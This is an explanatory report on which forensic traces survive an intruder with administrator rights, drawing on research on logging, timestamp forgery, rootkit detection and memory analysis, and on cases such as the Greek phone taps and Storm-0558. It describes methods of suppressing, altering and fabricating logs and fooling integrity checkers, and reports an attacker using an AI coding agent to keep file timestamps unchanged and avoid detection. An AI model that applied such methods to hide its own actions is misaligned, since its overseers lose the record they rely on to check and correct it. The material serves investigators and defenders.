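# What forensic evidence survives an intruder with administrator rights, and what that means for AI agents

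## What can an intruder with administrator rights change?

Digital forensics reconstructs past events from the data that computers store. Investigators use it after break-ins, frauds and leaks, and much of their evidence comes from logs. Kent and Souppaya's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. Each entry describes one event, such as a login or a change to an account. Logs were originally meant to help find faults. Eric Allman wrote syslog, the traditional Unix logging system, to collect debugging output from other programs, and according to Peisert's *Forensics For System Administrators* (2005), Allman has said that forensics played no part in its design.

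A trace is any record or leftover from which an investigator can infer a past action, such as a log entry, the date on a file, or the bill for a rented server.

The computer an intruder breaks into also writes the log of the break-in. Administrator rights, called root on Unix-like systems, let someone change any software, file or setting on a system. A log is usually a file, so an intruder with these rights can change it too. People obtain these rights by exploiting a flaw, stealing a password or being hired to look after the machine, and some organisations now give them to AI agents. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites an older survey in which analysts had found evidence of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated, a figure that leaves out any tampering nobody noticed.

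### The layers of a system

Software on a computer runs in layers, and a lower layer generally controls the ones above it. Applications, such as web servers, databases and the program that handles logins, are at the top. Below them, the kernel, the core of the operating system, gives every program its memory, files and network connections. Many servers are virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine, and a further layer, the hypervisor, divides the hardware among them. Firmware is software built into the hardware, and it runs first when the power comes on. Cloud providers add a control plane, the interface through which customers create and change machines, accounts and permissions. A single instruction there can delete a virtual machine and everything on it.

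Administrator rights give an intruder control of every application on a machine and, on Windows, effectively of the kernel too. Microsoft publishes a list of the security boundaries it commits to defending in Windows. It explicitly excludes the boundary between administrator and kernel, because an administrator can already turn off security features and uninstall security updates. By default, Microsoft does not fix a flaw that only lets an administrator into the kernel. The exception is the Secure Kernel, a separate kernel that the hypervisor protects from the main one.

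The boundary is a little different on Linux. The developer Matthew Garrett, who spent seven years on the problem, wrote on the blog mjg59 that "Root is a user", distinct from the kernel. He also called the boundary historically very porous, since root could load new code into the running kernel. A feature named lockdown now closes most of those openings. According to the Linux manual's *kernel_lockdown(7)* page, it turns on automatically when a machine starts under Secure Boot, a check by which the firmware runs only authorised start-up code. Lockdown makes it harder for root to rewrite the kernel, but it helps an investigator less than one might hope, because root can still replace the logging program and edit its files.

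An intruder's administrator rights normally don't extend below the kernel. An administrator inside a virtual machine should have no control over the hypervisor or neighbouring virtual machines, and Microsoft treats a flaw that lets one virtual machine tamper with another as something to fix. However, whoever administers the hypervisor can ordinarily alter the disks of every virtual machine it runs. An administrator can often start a firmware update, but on many machines the hardware rejects updates that the manufacturer has not signed.

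Administrator rights on a virtual machine do not include access to the control plane, which has its own accounts. But machines often store a key to the cloud account they run in, and an intruder who finds it may be able to turn off logging for the whole account. *CAPEC-268*, an entry on log manipulation in MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods, lists disabling cloud logs as a related technique.

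Trust domains are therefore more useful than individual machines for describing what an intruder can change. A trust domain is everything an intruder can alter with one set of credentials or through one compromised component. Twenty servers with the same administrator password form a single trust domain, even if they are far apart.

### The path of a log entry

When someone logs in to a Linux server over the network, the login program checks the password and reports the result to the kernel's audit component. Red Hat's *Auditing the system*, the manual for a widely used version of Linux, explains that this component compares events with a set of rules and passes the matching ones to a logging program, which writes them to a file on the local disk. An intruder with administrator rights can change the rules so that logins no longer produce entries. The audit component can also record changes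 to its own configuration, so the last accurate entry may be the record of that change.

A log entry waits in memory before it reaches secure storage. A modern machine can generate hundreds of thousands of entries a second, and it would slow down badly if it had to send each one to secure storage before carrying on. Ahmad and colleagues measured data moving up to 78 times as fast in large messages as in small ones. Existing systems therefore send entries in batches, sometimes tens of seconds apart, but an attacker can reach the waiting entries within a few hundred milliseconds of starting the attack. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) calls the delay between an event and its logging the tamper window. An intruder needs control of the kernel or the logging program to exploit it.

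Anyone with administrator rights can change or delete a log entry stored on the local disk. An entry may also disappear without an intruder. Kent and Souppaya mention logs that hold only the latest 10,000 events, or 100 megabytes, and that overwrite old entries or stop recording when full.

A forwarder, another program on the same server, sends a copy of the log messages across the network. The intruder can stop it, filter what it sends or send false messages in its place. An attacker who controls part of the network route can also interfere, even without rights on the server. Gerhards (2009) warns in *The Syslog Protocol*, the standard for such messages, that the protocol does not ensure delivery, so a message can be lost without the receiver knowing. An attacker on the route may also change messages, or record normal traffic and replay it later. Encrypting and authenticating the connection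 largely stops this attacker, but not an intruder with administrator rights on the server, who controls the messages before they are sent.

The copy goes to a collector, a server that gathers logs from many machines. If the collector has separate accounts, administrator rights on the first server don't let the intruder edit the logs on the collector. Peisert recommends different passwords, different login keys and a different operating system for the collector, so that the intruder can't break into it through the flaw that let them into the first server.

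Two weaknesses remain even then. Kent and Souppaya note that in some organisations the console staff use to read the logs also manages the log servers, so a stolen console account could give an intruder as much access as the collector's own password. The intruder can also still send messages from the server to the collector, and Gerhards describes an attacker who fills the collector's disk with false ones. If the collector makes room by overwriting its oldest records, an intruder who has permission only to add entries can use it to delete earlier ones.

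### Suppression, alteration and fabrication

Researchers have sorted the ways of defeating an investigation into many overlapping categories. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 123 publications and traced these categories back to 2005, when an early scheme listed destroying evidence, hiding it, manipulating it and preventing its creation. A later scheme added counterfeiting. For records, three terms are enough. Suppression leaves a record missing because the intruder deleted it or kept the machine from making it. Alteration leaves the record in place with false contents, such as another user's name on the login. Fabrication adds a record of something that never happened.

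Clearing an entire log is conspicuous. Kent and Souppaya reproduce a Windows security log entry that records the clearing of the log and the account that did it. InformIT's *Defending Your Log Files* notes that an empty log attracts attention, so a careful intruder would rather remove single lines and leave the normal ones. Altering entries takes more skill, because the intruder has to understand the format and also change any other record of the event that contradicts the new version. Fabricated entries may do the most damage to an inquiry. If investigators believe one, it can supply an alibi or implicate an innocent person, and if they discover it is false, they have reason to doubt the other entries.

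In the review by Schneider and colleagues, 42 of the papers dealt with falsifying or manipulating data and 19 with wiping it. These counts reflect what researchers find worth studying, so they are weak evidence about what intruders do. Researchers probably find plain deletion less interesting.

### Before and after the compromise

Once an intruder has administrator rights, they can make the machine write whatever log entries they want. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no security measure can protect entries written after that moment, and Ahmad and colleagues disregard such entries in their design. Earlier entries were genuine when the machine wrote them, so the only question is whether anyone has changed them since.

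An outsider commonly breaks in with the rights of some minor program and becomes administrator later, by exploiting a second flaw. The machine can log both steps while its logging is still reliable. The entries an investigator most wants, which show how the intruder got in, are therefore in the reliable part of the record. But they are also the newest entries in that part, so they are the most likely to be still waiting in memory to be saved.

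Later entries can still be useful. Peisert investigated a supercomputer on which an intruder had gained root, and a local file of the commands users had run helped show what the intruder did. Nobody had copied the file to another machine, so it survived only because the intruder left it alone, which Peisert attributes to luck. An investigator can use such a record as a lead and compare it with others, but cannot vouch for it.

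The moment of compromise still matters when a server sends its log entries to a collector. For entries that arrive after that moment, the collector can establish that the server sent a certain message at a certain time, but not whether the message is true.

### Prevention, detection and completeness

People who call a log "secure" may mean any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

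Preventing an intruder from changing the record requires storage outside the intruder's reach. Ahmad and colleagues built a small device that receives entries from a computer and does not let that computer change or delete them. Entries reached the device within 15 milliseconds, and before risky events, such as the start of a new program, the computer waited until all earlier entries were safely stored there. The programs they tested ran 6.3% slower on average.

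A record is tamper-evident if a change to it will be detected. Cryptography can provide this property without special storage, but as Schneier and Kelsey point out, no cryptographic method can stop an intruder from deleting entries. The investigator learns that something was deleted but may never learn what. Some systems compute one proof of integrity for a whole batch of entries, so a failed check doesn't identify the altered entry. Others raise false alarms, because a machine that crashes partway through an update can leave the same broken proof as an intruder.

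A log is complete if it contains every entry it should. Zhao and colleagues put several logging systems under heavy load and found that the existing ones lost between 31% and 98% of their entries, with no attacker involved. Their own design lost almost none. If a machine drops entries before computing the proof of integrity, the remaining entries will still pass the check, even if most of the log is missing. Entries can also be missing because the system never generated them. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues examined audit systems intended to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system, and concluded that these generate no entries for the vast majority of attack events. InformIT's advice comes from an investigator who often found logging off by default on many of the servers in question.

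Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish afterwards, because the evidence for it has to come from another source. If messages are numbered in sequence, a gap in the numbers shows that some are missing, but an event that no logging rule covered was never numbered, so it leaves no gap.

### A hypothesis

This suggests, as a working hypothesis, that a trace survives when the intruder has no rights over the place where it is stored. If an intruder destroyed records without any such rights, that would count against the hypothesis, and flooding a collector comes close to this. Traces that survive inside the trust domain would not refute it, because intruders sometimes run out of time, forget files or never learn that they exist, as on Peisert's supercomputer, but an organisation cannot rely on that. The hypothesis covers only whether a trace survives, not whether it is accurate, since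 a well-defended collector also preserves false messages.

The rights that matter differ from place to place:

| Where the record is | Rights needed to rewrite it |
|---|---|
| Memory of the machine, before storage | Control of the kernel or the logging program; administrator rights usually suffice |
| Log file on the local disk | Administrator rights on the machine |
| Message on its way to the collector | Control of part of the network route, if the connection lacks encryption and authentication |
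| Remote collector | Administrator rights on the collector, or on a console that manages it |
| Records that the hypervisor keeps | Administrator rights on the hypervisor, or a flaw that lets a virtual machine break out |
| Activity log of a cloud account | Control-plane rights over the place where the log is stored; rights over logging settings can stop new entries |

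## What is left on the compromised machine itself?

An intruder with administrator rights could in principle change every record on a machine, but they would have to find them all first. Computers usually record an action in several places. When someone downloads a picture with a web browser on Windows, the browser records the address in its history database and caches parts of the page. The file system gives the new file an entry in its master table, with two sets of timestamps, and notes the change in a journal that helps it recover from crashes. According to the website Trackr.Live, this journal may go back days on a quiet machine. Some of the same information also stays in memory. If an intruder edits the time of the visit in the history database, it will no longer match the other records.

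### The effort of a consistent forgery

*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten master's students tried to make such changes consistently. Each had two weeks and the administrator's password to a Windows 10 virtual machine. On it, a fictitious suspect had opened an email explaining that a certain word meant illegal material, then searched for the word and downloaded pictures. The students had to make it look as if the email was opened after the search and downloads, so that the suspect would seem not to have known what the word meant when searching for it. They had to do this on the running machine, as intruders usually must.

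The students' corrections left new traces. Some were contradictions in the records they altered, which the paper calls first-order traces. Others were second-order traces of the tampering itself, such as a record that someone had run a timestamp editor. Three students chose inconspicuous tools to leave fewer second-order traces. Two didn't try to remove them, and one wrote that doing so "would be practically impossible and would continue indefinitely". The other students removed them, then the traces of the removal, and so on. Only a few students got as far as the file system's own records. Two left the Windows event logs alone because they didn't know what to change in them and thought an empty log would look suspicious. Three decided not to alter the email because the mail server might have kept a copy.

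Earlier experiments tested whether examiners notice a forgery when the forger works on a copy of the data and can change every bit of it. In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (Freiling and Hösch, 2018), students altered a disk image to suggest a website visit that never took place. The students who examined the images caught every forgery and wrongly rejected one genuine image. *Tampering with digital evidence is hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020) repeated the experiment with copies of memory, where students had to plant a false network connection. These forgeries took over 15 hours on average, compared with about 9 for a disk. At a forensics conference, five teams, mostly of professionals and academics, then gave 183 verdicts on such memory images and got 159 right. They accepted a forgery as genuine in 16 of 91 cases and rejected a genuine image in 8 of 92.

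Those error rates would cause more trouble in practice than in the contest, where about half the images were forgeries. If only one image in a hundred were a forgery, teams with the same error rates would catch it 82% of the time, but they would also reject eight or nine of the 99 genuine images. Only about 9% of their accusations would be correct. Careful examiners would probably do better, since at least one team seems to have guessed as time ran out. Even so, an apparent contradiction in the data is not enough to show tampering.

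Time and knowledge were the students' main limits, and AI agents may ease both. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2020), a catalogue entry updated in May 2026, lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keep files' original timestamps to avoid detection. An agent that kept trying for longer than a student might well reach the lower layers too, but it still couldn't edit the mail server's copy without rights on that server.

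### What to collect first

Investigators can destroy evidence themselves, because any program they run on the machine overwrites some of its memory. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), an internet best-practice document, therefore recommends collecting evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever would disappear soonest. Its example starts with the processor's registers and cache, then moves to memory, including the tables of network routes and running processes, followed by temporary file systems, the disk, remote logs, the physical layout of the network, and finally archived media.

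This order ranks data by how quickly it disappears by itself, not by how easily an intruder can change it. Remote logs come after the disk, although an intruder with administrator rights can edit the disk but often not the logs.

Experts have disagreed about whether to turn the machine off. Brezinski and Killalea advise against it until the investigator has collected everything, because shutting down would lose the contents of memory and the intruder may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. Disconnecting the machine from the network is also risky, since that can trigger a program that erases the intruder's traces. Peisert also distrusts the shutdown command but recommends pulling the plug in almost all cases where the system can go down, to prevent further changes to the disk. Peisert left memory analysis out of that advice, and memory is now much more useful to an investigator.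 Virtual machines largely avoid the problem, because an operator can pause them from the hypervisor and copy both memory and disk.

### How long deleted files last

On a traditional file system, deleting a file disconnects its name from its contents and marks the space as free. The contents stay on the disk until the system reuses the space. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, who wrote an early collection of free forensic tools, studied how long that takes. Venema's slides, *Forensic Discovery*, give the half-life of deleted contents, the time until half are gone, on three servers. It was 35 days on one FreeBSD machine and 12 on another. On a Linux machine, it was 17 days for the main file system and 19 for a second one.

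If the decay is steady, the fraction left after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life. If an intruder deletes a log and nobody notices for three weeks, an investigator could expect to recover about 66% of it with a half-life of 35 days, but only 30% with a half-life of 12. After a year, less than a thousandth would be left even with the longer half-life. Real decay is less steady, because the file systems that Venema describes divide the disk into zones, and a deleted file in one zone survives heavy writing in another. Deleted data can therefore outlast existing files, which any program can still change.

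The dates and other attributes of a deleted file can also remain useful. In *Files wanted, dead or alive*, an article in Dr. Dobb's, Venema recounts a break-in on a friend's Solaris machine, where the intruder had deleted most of the files. From what was left, Farmer and Venema immediately saw which account the intruder had used. Within days they found evidence of several more break-ins over the preceding 12 months.

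These figures come from magnetic disks and shouldn't be applied to a modern server. When a system deletes a file on a solid-state drive, it usually sends the drive a list of the freed blocks, either immediately or during a regular clean-up. The drive may then erase those blocks without waiting for new data, so the contents can be gone within minutes. Removable memory cards differ from both. *Understanding Deleted File Decay on Removable Media Using Differential Analysis* found that the survival of deleted files on these cards depended on their size, the size of the new files, and how often the device overwrote data.

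With disk encryption, an investigator who cuts the power can lose access to much more evidence. While the machine runs, the key is in memory and the investigator may be able to read the disk. Once the power is off, nothing on the disk, including deleted files, can be read without the key.

Containers leave even less time to collect evidence. A container is an isolated group of programs that shares its host's kernel. Many organisations create and delete containers automatically, sometimes within minutes, and a container's local files normally disappear with it. Paraben's *Memory Forensics Beyond the Endpoint*, a blog post by a forensics company, recommends checkpoints, which save a container's running programs and their memory. Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers, can make checkpoints, but someone has to request one while the container still exists.

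### Comparing two views of the same machine

A rootkit is software that hides an intruder by changing what the system reports about itself. When an administrator lists the files in a folder, the operating system provides the list, and a rootkit can remove its own files from it. Brezinski and Killalea recommend bringing clean programs on a read-only disc, but warn that even these may give incomplete results if the rootkit is in the kernel.

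Cross-view detection uses a rootkit's hiding as evidence. The investigator gets one list from the running system and another by a route that avoids the rootkit, and anything that appears only in the second list is hidden. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes a Microsoft research tool built on this principle. GhostBuster listed files through the ordinary Windows functions, then read the file system's master table directly and compared the two. It did the same for Windows settings and running programs. Because a rootkit with enough rights could also interfere with the direct reading, the researchers added a scan in which they started the computer from a clean CD and read the disk while the rootkit was not running.

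GhostBuster detected all 12 of the real programs it was tested on, including rootkits, a keylogger and four commercial products for hiding files, although they hid things in many different ways. The search for hidden files took between 30 seconds and 7 minutes on seven of the eight test machines, and 38 minutes on the eighth, which held far more data. Starting the machine from the CD added up to three minutes. The search for hidden programs took at most five seconds.

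False alarms were rare because legitimate programs seldom hide. The file comparison inside the running system produced none. The outside scan produced seven on one machine and at most two on each of the others, mostly log and temporary files that had changed during the restart. When Wang and colleagues switched off an infected virtual machine and read its disk from the host, they got no false alarms, because nothing could change between the two scans.

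In another test, the researchers ran the comparison from inside a commercial virus scanner that had failed to find a well-known rootkit. The comparison would now expose the rootkit if it hid its files from the scanner, and the scanner would recognise the files if they were left visible.

Cross-view detection finds only what an intruder hides from the system's own lists. It misses a malicious program that sits openly in a folder under an ordinary name, and a legitimate program into which an intruder has inserted code, because each appears in both views. The 12 programs were already in circulation, so the result is weak evidence about an intruder who expects the comparison.

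### Hidden processes in memory

Venema notes that early rootkits replaced commands on the disk and were easy to find there, whereas later ones changed the running kernel and might not appear on the disk. Investigators therefore copy a machine's memory and analyse the copy on another computer. *An Explainable Memory Forensics Approach for Malware Analysis* (2026) lists hidden processes, injected code, malicious kernel modules and passwords or keys among what current tools recover from Windows memory. Memory can also hold readable data that never reached the disk. Venema saved a text file in an encrypted Windows folder, checked that the disk held no readable copy and logged off. A copy of the memory still contained 99.6% of the text.

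The kernel keeps a record of each process, or running program, and links the records into a list that it consults when someone asks what is running. FU, one of the rootkits in Microsoft's test, removed a process from this list, but the process kept running because Windows does not use the list to share out processor time. GhostBuster found the process only by following a different kernel structure. An analyst with a copy of memory can go further by carving, which means searching all of the copy for data with the shape of a process record, whether or not any list leads there. *Exploiting the Rootkit Paradox with Windows Memory Analysis* explains that this works because a rootkit has to run as well as hide, so the system must be able to find it.

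Copying the memory is the weak point, because a rootkit in the kernel may remove evidence first or supply false data to a copying program that runs on the compromised machine. Stüttgen and Cohen (2013) tested a representative sample of the copying tools then in use and found that very simple countermeasures defeated them. They built one that relied less on the operating system, though a sufficiently advanced rootkit might still defeat it. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) concludes that no purely software-based method can guarantee a reliable copy. *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025) describes a copying tool that runs in the firmware, below the kernel. An organisation must install it before the break-in, the paper tests it only on a virtual machine, and an intruder who controls the firmware could presumably defeat it.

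A copy of memory can contain errors even without an intruder. Copying takes minutes, and memory keeps changing during that time, so the start and end of the copy come from different moments. Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, made ten copies of a Linux machine's memory while it ran ordinary office programs. They recorded every change the kernel made, so they knew what each copy should have contained. Each copy had from about 2,000 to more than 20,000 errors in the kernel's records. On average, 23% of process records were affected.

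In one memory copy, a word processor and an email program appeared to contain memory that belonged to the login screen, which an analyst could easily mistake for injected code. Of 33 functions in Volatility, a standard analysis tool, 32 relied on data with such errors, all except the one that finds processes by carving. A process that turns up by carving but is missing from the process list may be hidden, or it may have started or ended during the copying. To tell which, the analyst needs a second sign or a copy taken while the machine was paused.

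### The records a leaked tool left behind

In 2017 the Dutch security company Fox-IT recovered Windows event log entries that had been removed with a hacking tool. The tool was one of a set, allegedly from the US National Security Agency, that a group called The Shadow Brokers had published. It removed single entries, renumbered the later ones and recalculated the log's checksums, so no gap appeared and the methods that had exposed other log editors failed.

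Fox-IT's *Detection and recovery of NSA's covered up tracks* (2017) explains that the tool hid a log entry without erasing it. The tool made the preceding entry appear longer, so that the hidden entry looked like surplus data at its end. Every log viewer Fox-IT tried stopped reading before that data. Fox-IT wrote a program that looks for the surplus and restores the entry in full, with its original number, time and message. An investigator can then also learn which events the intruder most wanted to hide.

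The recovery depended on how that one tool worked, and Fox-IT thought it very likely that the agency had since changed its tools. The checksums gave no protection because anyone who can edit the log can recalculate them without knowing a secret. A copy on a central log server should still contain the removed entry, though Fox-IT expects an advanced attacker to break into that server first.

### A break-in that nobody could explain

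*Principles-Driven Forensic Analysis* (Peisert, Bishop and colleagues, 2006) describes a case in which very little evidence was left. A Linux machine had all current security updates, a firewall, network intrusion detection and a program that checks files for changes. Its administrators learned of the break-in from a colleague at another site, whose machines the Linux machine was attacking. They found a password-guessing tool, signs that someone had replaced several standard programs, and log entries for successful logins to accounts that normally don't allow them. They never proved how the intruder got in or what the intruder did.

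Peisert's account of the same case also describes successful logins that appeared in one log but were missing from a separate log of user sessions. In the first log, one process had recorded a failed login in the same second that another recorded a success. Peisert inferred that the intruder had exploited a software flaw rather than logged in with a stolen password, because the session log showed no authorised user at the time. This is plausible, but an intruder with administrator rights could have removed the session from the log, and the user command histories had already disappeared.

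Peisert and colleagues suspected a buffer overflow, an attack in which a program writes more data into memory than it has set aside space for. None of the tools on the machine recorded what programs wrote to memory, so even untouched logs could not have confirmed it. The authors drew up five principles for better records:

1. Record the whole system, including what happens inside programs.
2. Don't let assumptions about likely attackers decide what to record.
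3. Record the effects of actions as well as the actions.
4. Keep the context, such as a user's settings, that gives an event its meaning.
5. Present everything in a form that a human analyst can understand.

They admit that recording on this scale would slow a machine down considerably. The existing system that best met their first two principles could replay everything a machine had done, but the result was very hard for analysts to interpret. The principles cover what a machine records but not where it keeps the record, so they don't stop an intruder from deleting it.

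### Proof and leads

The most reliable evidence on the machine shows that something is there. If a scan from a clean system finds files that the running system conceals, the investigator can be confident that some software is hiding them. Similarly, the password-guessing tool found on the Linux machine proves that the tool was there, but not who put it there or when.

A deleted log entry recovered in its original format is good evidence that the event took place, particularly if it dates from before the intruder became administrator. Someone could plant such an entry, but they would have to expect a search for deleted data and make the forgery fit the surrounding records. Experiments by Schneider and colleagues suggest this is hard, though far from impossible.

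A single timestamp, login entry or command history is only a lead. Several that agree are more convincing, but an intruder with administrator rights can change them all, so they don't provide independent confirmation as a mail server's copy would. Contradictions between them are also only leads, because they can come from crashes, wrong clocks or slow memory copies as well as tampering.

Finding no trace of an intruder proves very little. A scan may come back clean because there is no rootkit, or because the rootkit uses a method the scan doesn't cover. An honest user and a careful intruder would both leave a log without suspicious logins.

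## What survived when outside intruders tampered with logs?

Governments and security companies have spent months or years investigating some large intrusions. The intruders had more skill and time than a student in an experiment. Reports from these investigations show which traces survived, and how much evidence organisations lost for reasons unrelated to the intruder.

### The Greek phone taps

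In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders planted software on three telephone exchanges of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company. An exchange is a computer that connects calls. The software copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, to mobile phones the intruders had set up. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

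The exchanges, made by Ericsson, had a built-in wiretapping function for police use. Normally an operator enters each court-ordered tap in a separate management program, and an audit can compare that list with the taps actually running. Vodafone had received the tapping function with a software upgrade in 2003 but hadn't bought the management program, so it had no list to compare with the running taps.

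The intruders could change the exchanges' operating software while it ran, which gave them at least administrator rights. Their rootkit hid their programs from the list of running software. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect it also falsified the checksums technicians use to verify the software before an upgrade. A hidden instruction let the intruders switch off the log of operators' commands and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off.

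On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. The exchange reported the failures automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault. Ericsson's investigators started with the dumps, which an exchange makes regularly by copying all its programs and data to help with repairs. They found the tapped numbers in the dumps, and then the intruders' programs. They reconstructed about 6,500 lines of code and ran the programs in a simulation to see how they behaved. They could then search older dumps to find out when the taps had been active, and who had called whom, when and for how long.

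The rootkit had deceived the operators but did not alter the dumps. Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that such software could falsify dumps too, and suggest a separate monitoring computer. Like the command history on Peisert's supercomputer, the dumps seem to have survived because the intruders didn't alter them, though they probably could have.

Routine maintenance and record disposal destroyed most of the evidence about who the intruders were. The exchanges kept their command logs for only five days, because the space was needed for billing data. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that gave access to the exchange management system. This erased their access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups. Vodafone also destroyed the visitor books for the period after the six months it was required to keep them. One of the exchanges stood on the grounds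 of another company, Intracom, which kept its own visitor records at the gate. These survived but couldn't show visits by Intracom's own staff, some of whom had the rare expertise to write such software.

Prevelakis and Spinellis also blame Vodafone for disabling the rogue software on 7 March, which they believe warned the intruders before anyone could locate the intruders' phones. But in their own timeline, those phones made no more calls from 4 March, the day Ericsson told Vodafone about the software, so something else may have warned the intruders. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody knew who the intruders were.

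### A stolen key to Microsoft's mailboxes

In May and June 2023 a group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the email of 22 organisations and about 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is a US government inquiry into the case.

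The group had a Microsoft signing key, but nobody has found evidence that it had administrator rights on Microsoft's mail servers. When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a digitally signed statement of who the user is, and the mail service opens the mailbox for anyone who presents a valid one. The group could sign its own tokens with the key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw, these tokens also worked for business and government accounts, so the group could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

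The intruder did not need to alter any logs. The logs correctly recorded that someone with a valid token had opened a mailbox, but the token falsely identified the intruder as the mailbox's owner.

The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening each mailbox with those that normally did so. On 16 June the rule raised several alerts. It had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft. The rule relied on the MailItemsAccessed log, which Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later imitated the theft of the emails and concluded that Storm-0558 could not have avoided creating entries in this log. The group could get into the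 mailboxes but, as far as anyone knows, could not change Microsoft's record of who opened them.

Microsoft found the other victims through tokens signed with the stolen key. Once Microsoft had withdrawn the key, none of its own systems used it, so any token signed with it had to be the group's work. More evidence came from a server that the group had rented from an American hosting company. The group had full control of the server's software, but the hosting company controlled the layer below. After receiving a legal demand, the hosting company handed over a copy of the server's disk on 21 June, and analysis revealed another compromised account at the State Department.

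Victims without the expensive licence could check very little. Microsoft turned on the detailed log for them, but it contained no earlier entries. On 21 June, the Commerce Department first heard that the group had taken its data. It later learned from logs supplied by Microsoft that the first access was on 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims didn't have the detailed log either.

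Even the start date of the intrusion is uncertain. The published date, 15 May, is a month before the State Department noticed anything. The Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier, because Microsoft normally kept these logs for 30 days. But Microsoft found that the first malicious access came only days after the group set up its servers, which supports a start in May.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of memory that a system saves when it fails. The group could have reached such a file in 2021, when it broke into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account. But Microsoft had no log or other evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump. It soon realised that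 the announcement was inaccurate, told the Board in November, and corrected it publicly in March 2024. Microsoft has no direct evidence that the two intrusions are connected. The Board's account leaves open whether the group erased the evidence of the theft or nobody ever recorded it.

### A device that checks itself

Many organisations have staff connect to the internal network from outside through a gateway. Ivanti makes such gateways and supplies an Integrity Checker Tool meant to show whether anyone has tampered with a device's software. In January 2024 the security company Volexity revealed that intruders were combining two flaws to take over Ivanti's gateways. According to iTnews' *Ivanti follows CISA discovery with new protection tool*, Volexity attributed the attacks to a Chinese state group, which had also compromised the checker to hide itself.

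The following month, in *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024), a joint advisory with agencies in several countries, CISA warned that intruders could deceive both the built-in checker and a separate external version. Both had failed to detect compromises in several of CISA's own investigations, so the agency must have established those compromises from other evidence. CISA also found in a laboratory that an intruder might keep root access even after a factory reset.

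CyberScoop reported that Ivanti sharply disagreed with this assessment. The company had released a new version of the external checker two days before the advisory, and the agencies urged customers to run it. The laboratory result shows that surviving a reset is possible, not that any intruder had done it. The failures of the older checkers are better established because they happened in real investigations.

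A built-in checker has the same weakness as GhostBuster's scan from inside a running system, but the owner of a sealed gateway often can't avoid this weakness by starting the device from a clean CD.

CISA's *Exploitation of Pulse Connect Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021) describes an intruder on an earlier generation of these gateways who modified a system program, then changed its timestamps to match those of legitimate programs. This would mislead an investigator looking for recently changed files, but comparing the program with the manufacturer's original would still reveal the modification.

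### Intruders who outlast the logs

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return at will, and spies install it on gateways and other network devices. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, studied many of these cases in 2025. Its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average, whereas organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Such an organisation, if it discovered its intruder on day 393, would have no logs from the first 303 days, including the day of the break-in, even if the intruder had deleted nothing.

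Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the devices themselves have very little storage and can't run the usual security software, so investigators may not find enough evidence on them even to confirm that an intruder was there. In its list of the year's campaigns, Mandiant lists BRICKSTORM with the same two Ivanti flaws that Volexity revealed in 2024.

Some long-term intruders also clear logs and disguise which files they have changed. Mandiant says this can make it nearly impossible to reconstruct what they stole and when. An organisation that can't show what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

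Mandiant also describes intruders who take over the hypervisor and copy the disks of the virtual machines running on it. This lets them steal an organisation's central database of accounts without logging in to the machine that holds it. That machine's logs may be untouched and a complete record of events inside it, yet contain nothing about the theft.

### The cases side by side

| Intrusion | What the intruder controlled | What the intruder spoiled | What exposed or reconstructed it | What remained unknown |
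|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–05 | The exchanges' operating software | List of running programs, command log and its alarm | Undelivered text messages; periodic dumps | Who did it, and how they got in |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | A key that opened almost any mailbox | Nothing known; forged tokens made access look legitimate | Microsoft's log of mailbox access; disk of a rented server | How the group got the key |
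| Pulse and Ivanti gateways, 2021 and 2024 | Administrator rights on the gateway | Timestamps; results of the integrity checker | CISA's investigations, independently of the checker | Whether a factory reset had removed the intruder |
| BRICKSTORM, investigated in 2025 | Network devices and hypervisors | Sometimes logs and timestamps; often nothing | Whatever the last 90 days of logs and the device still held | Often the way in and the extent of the theft |

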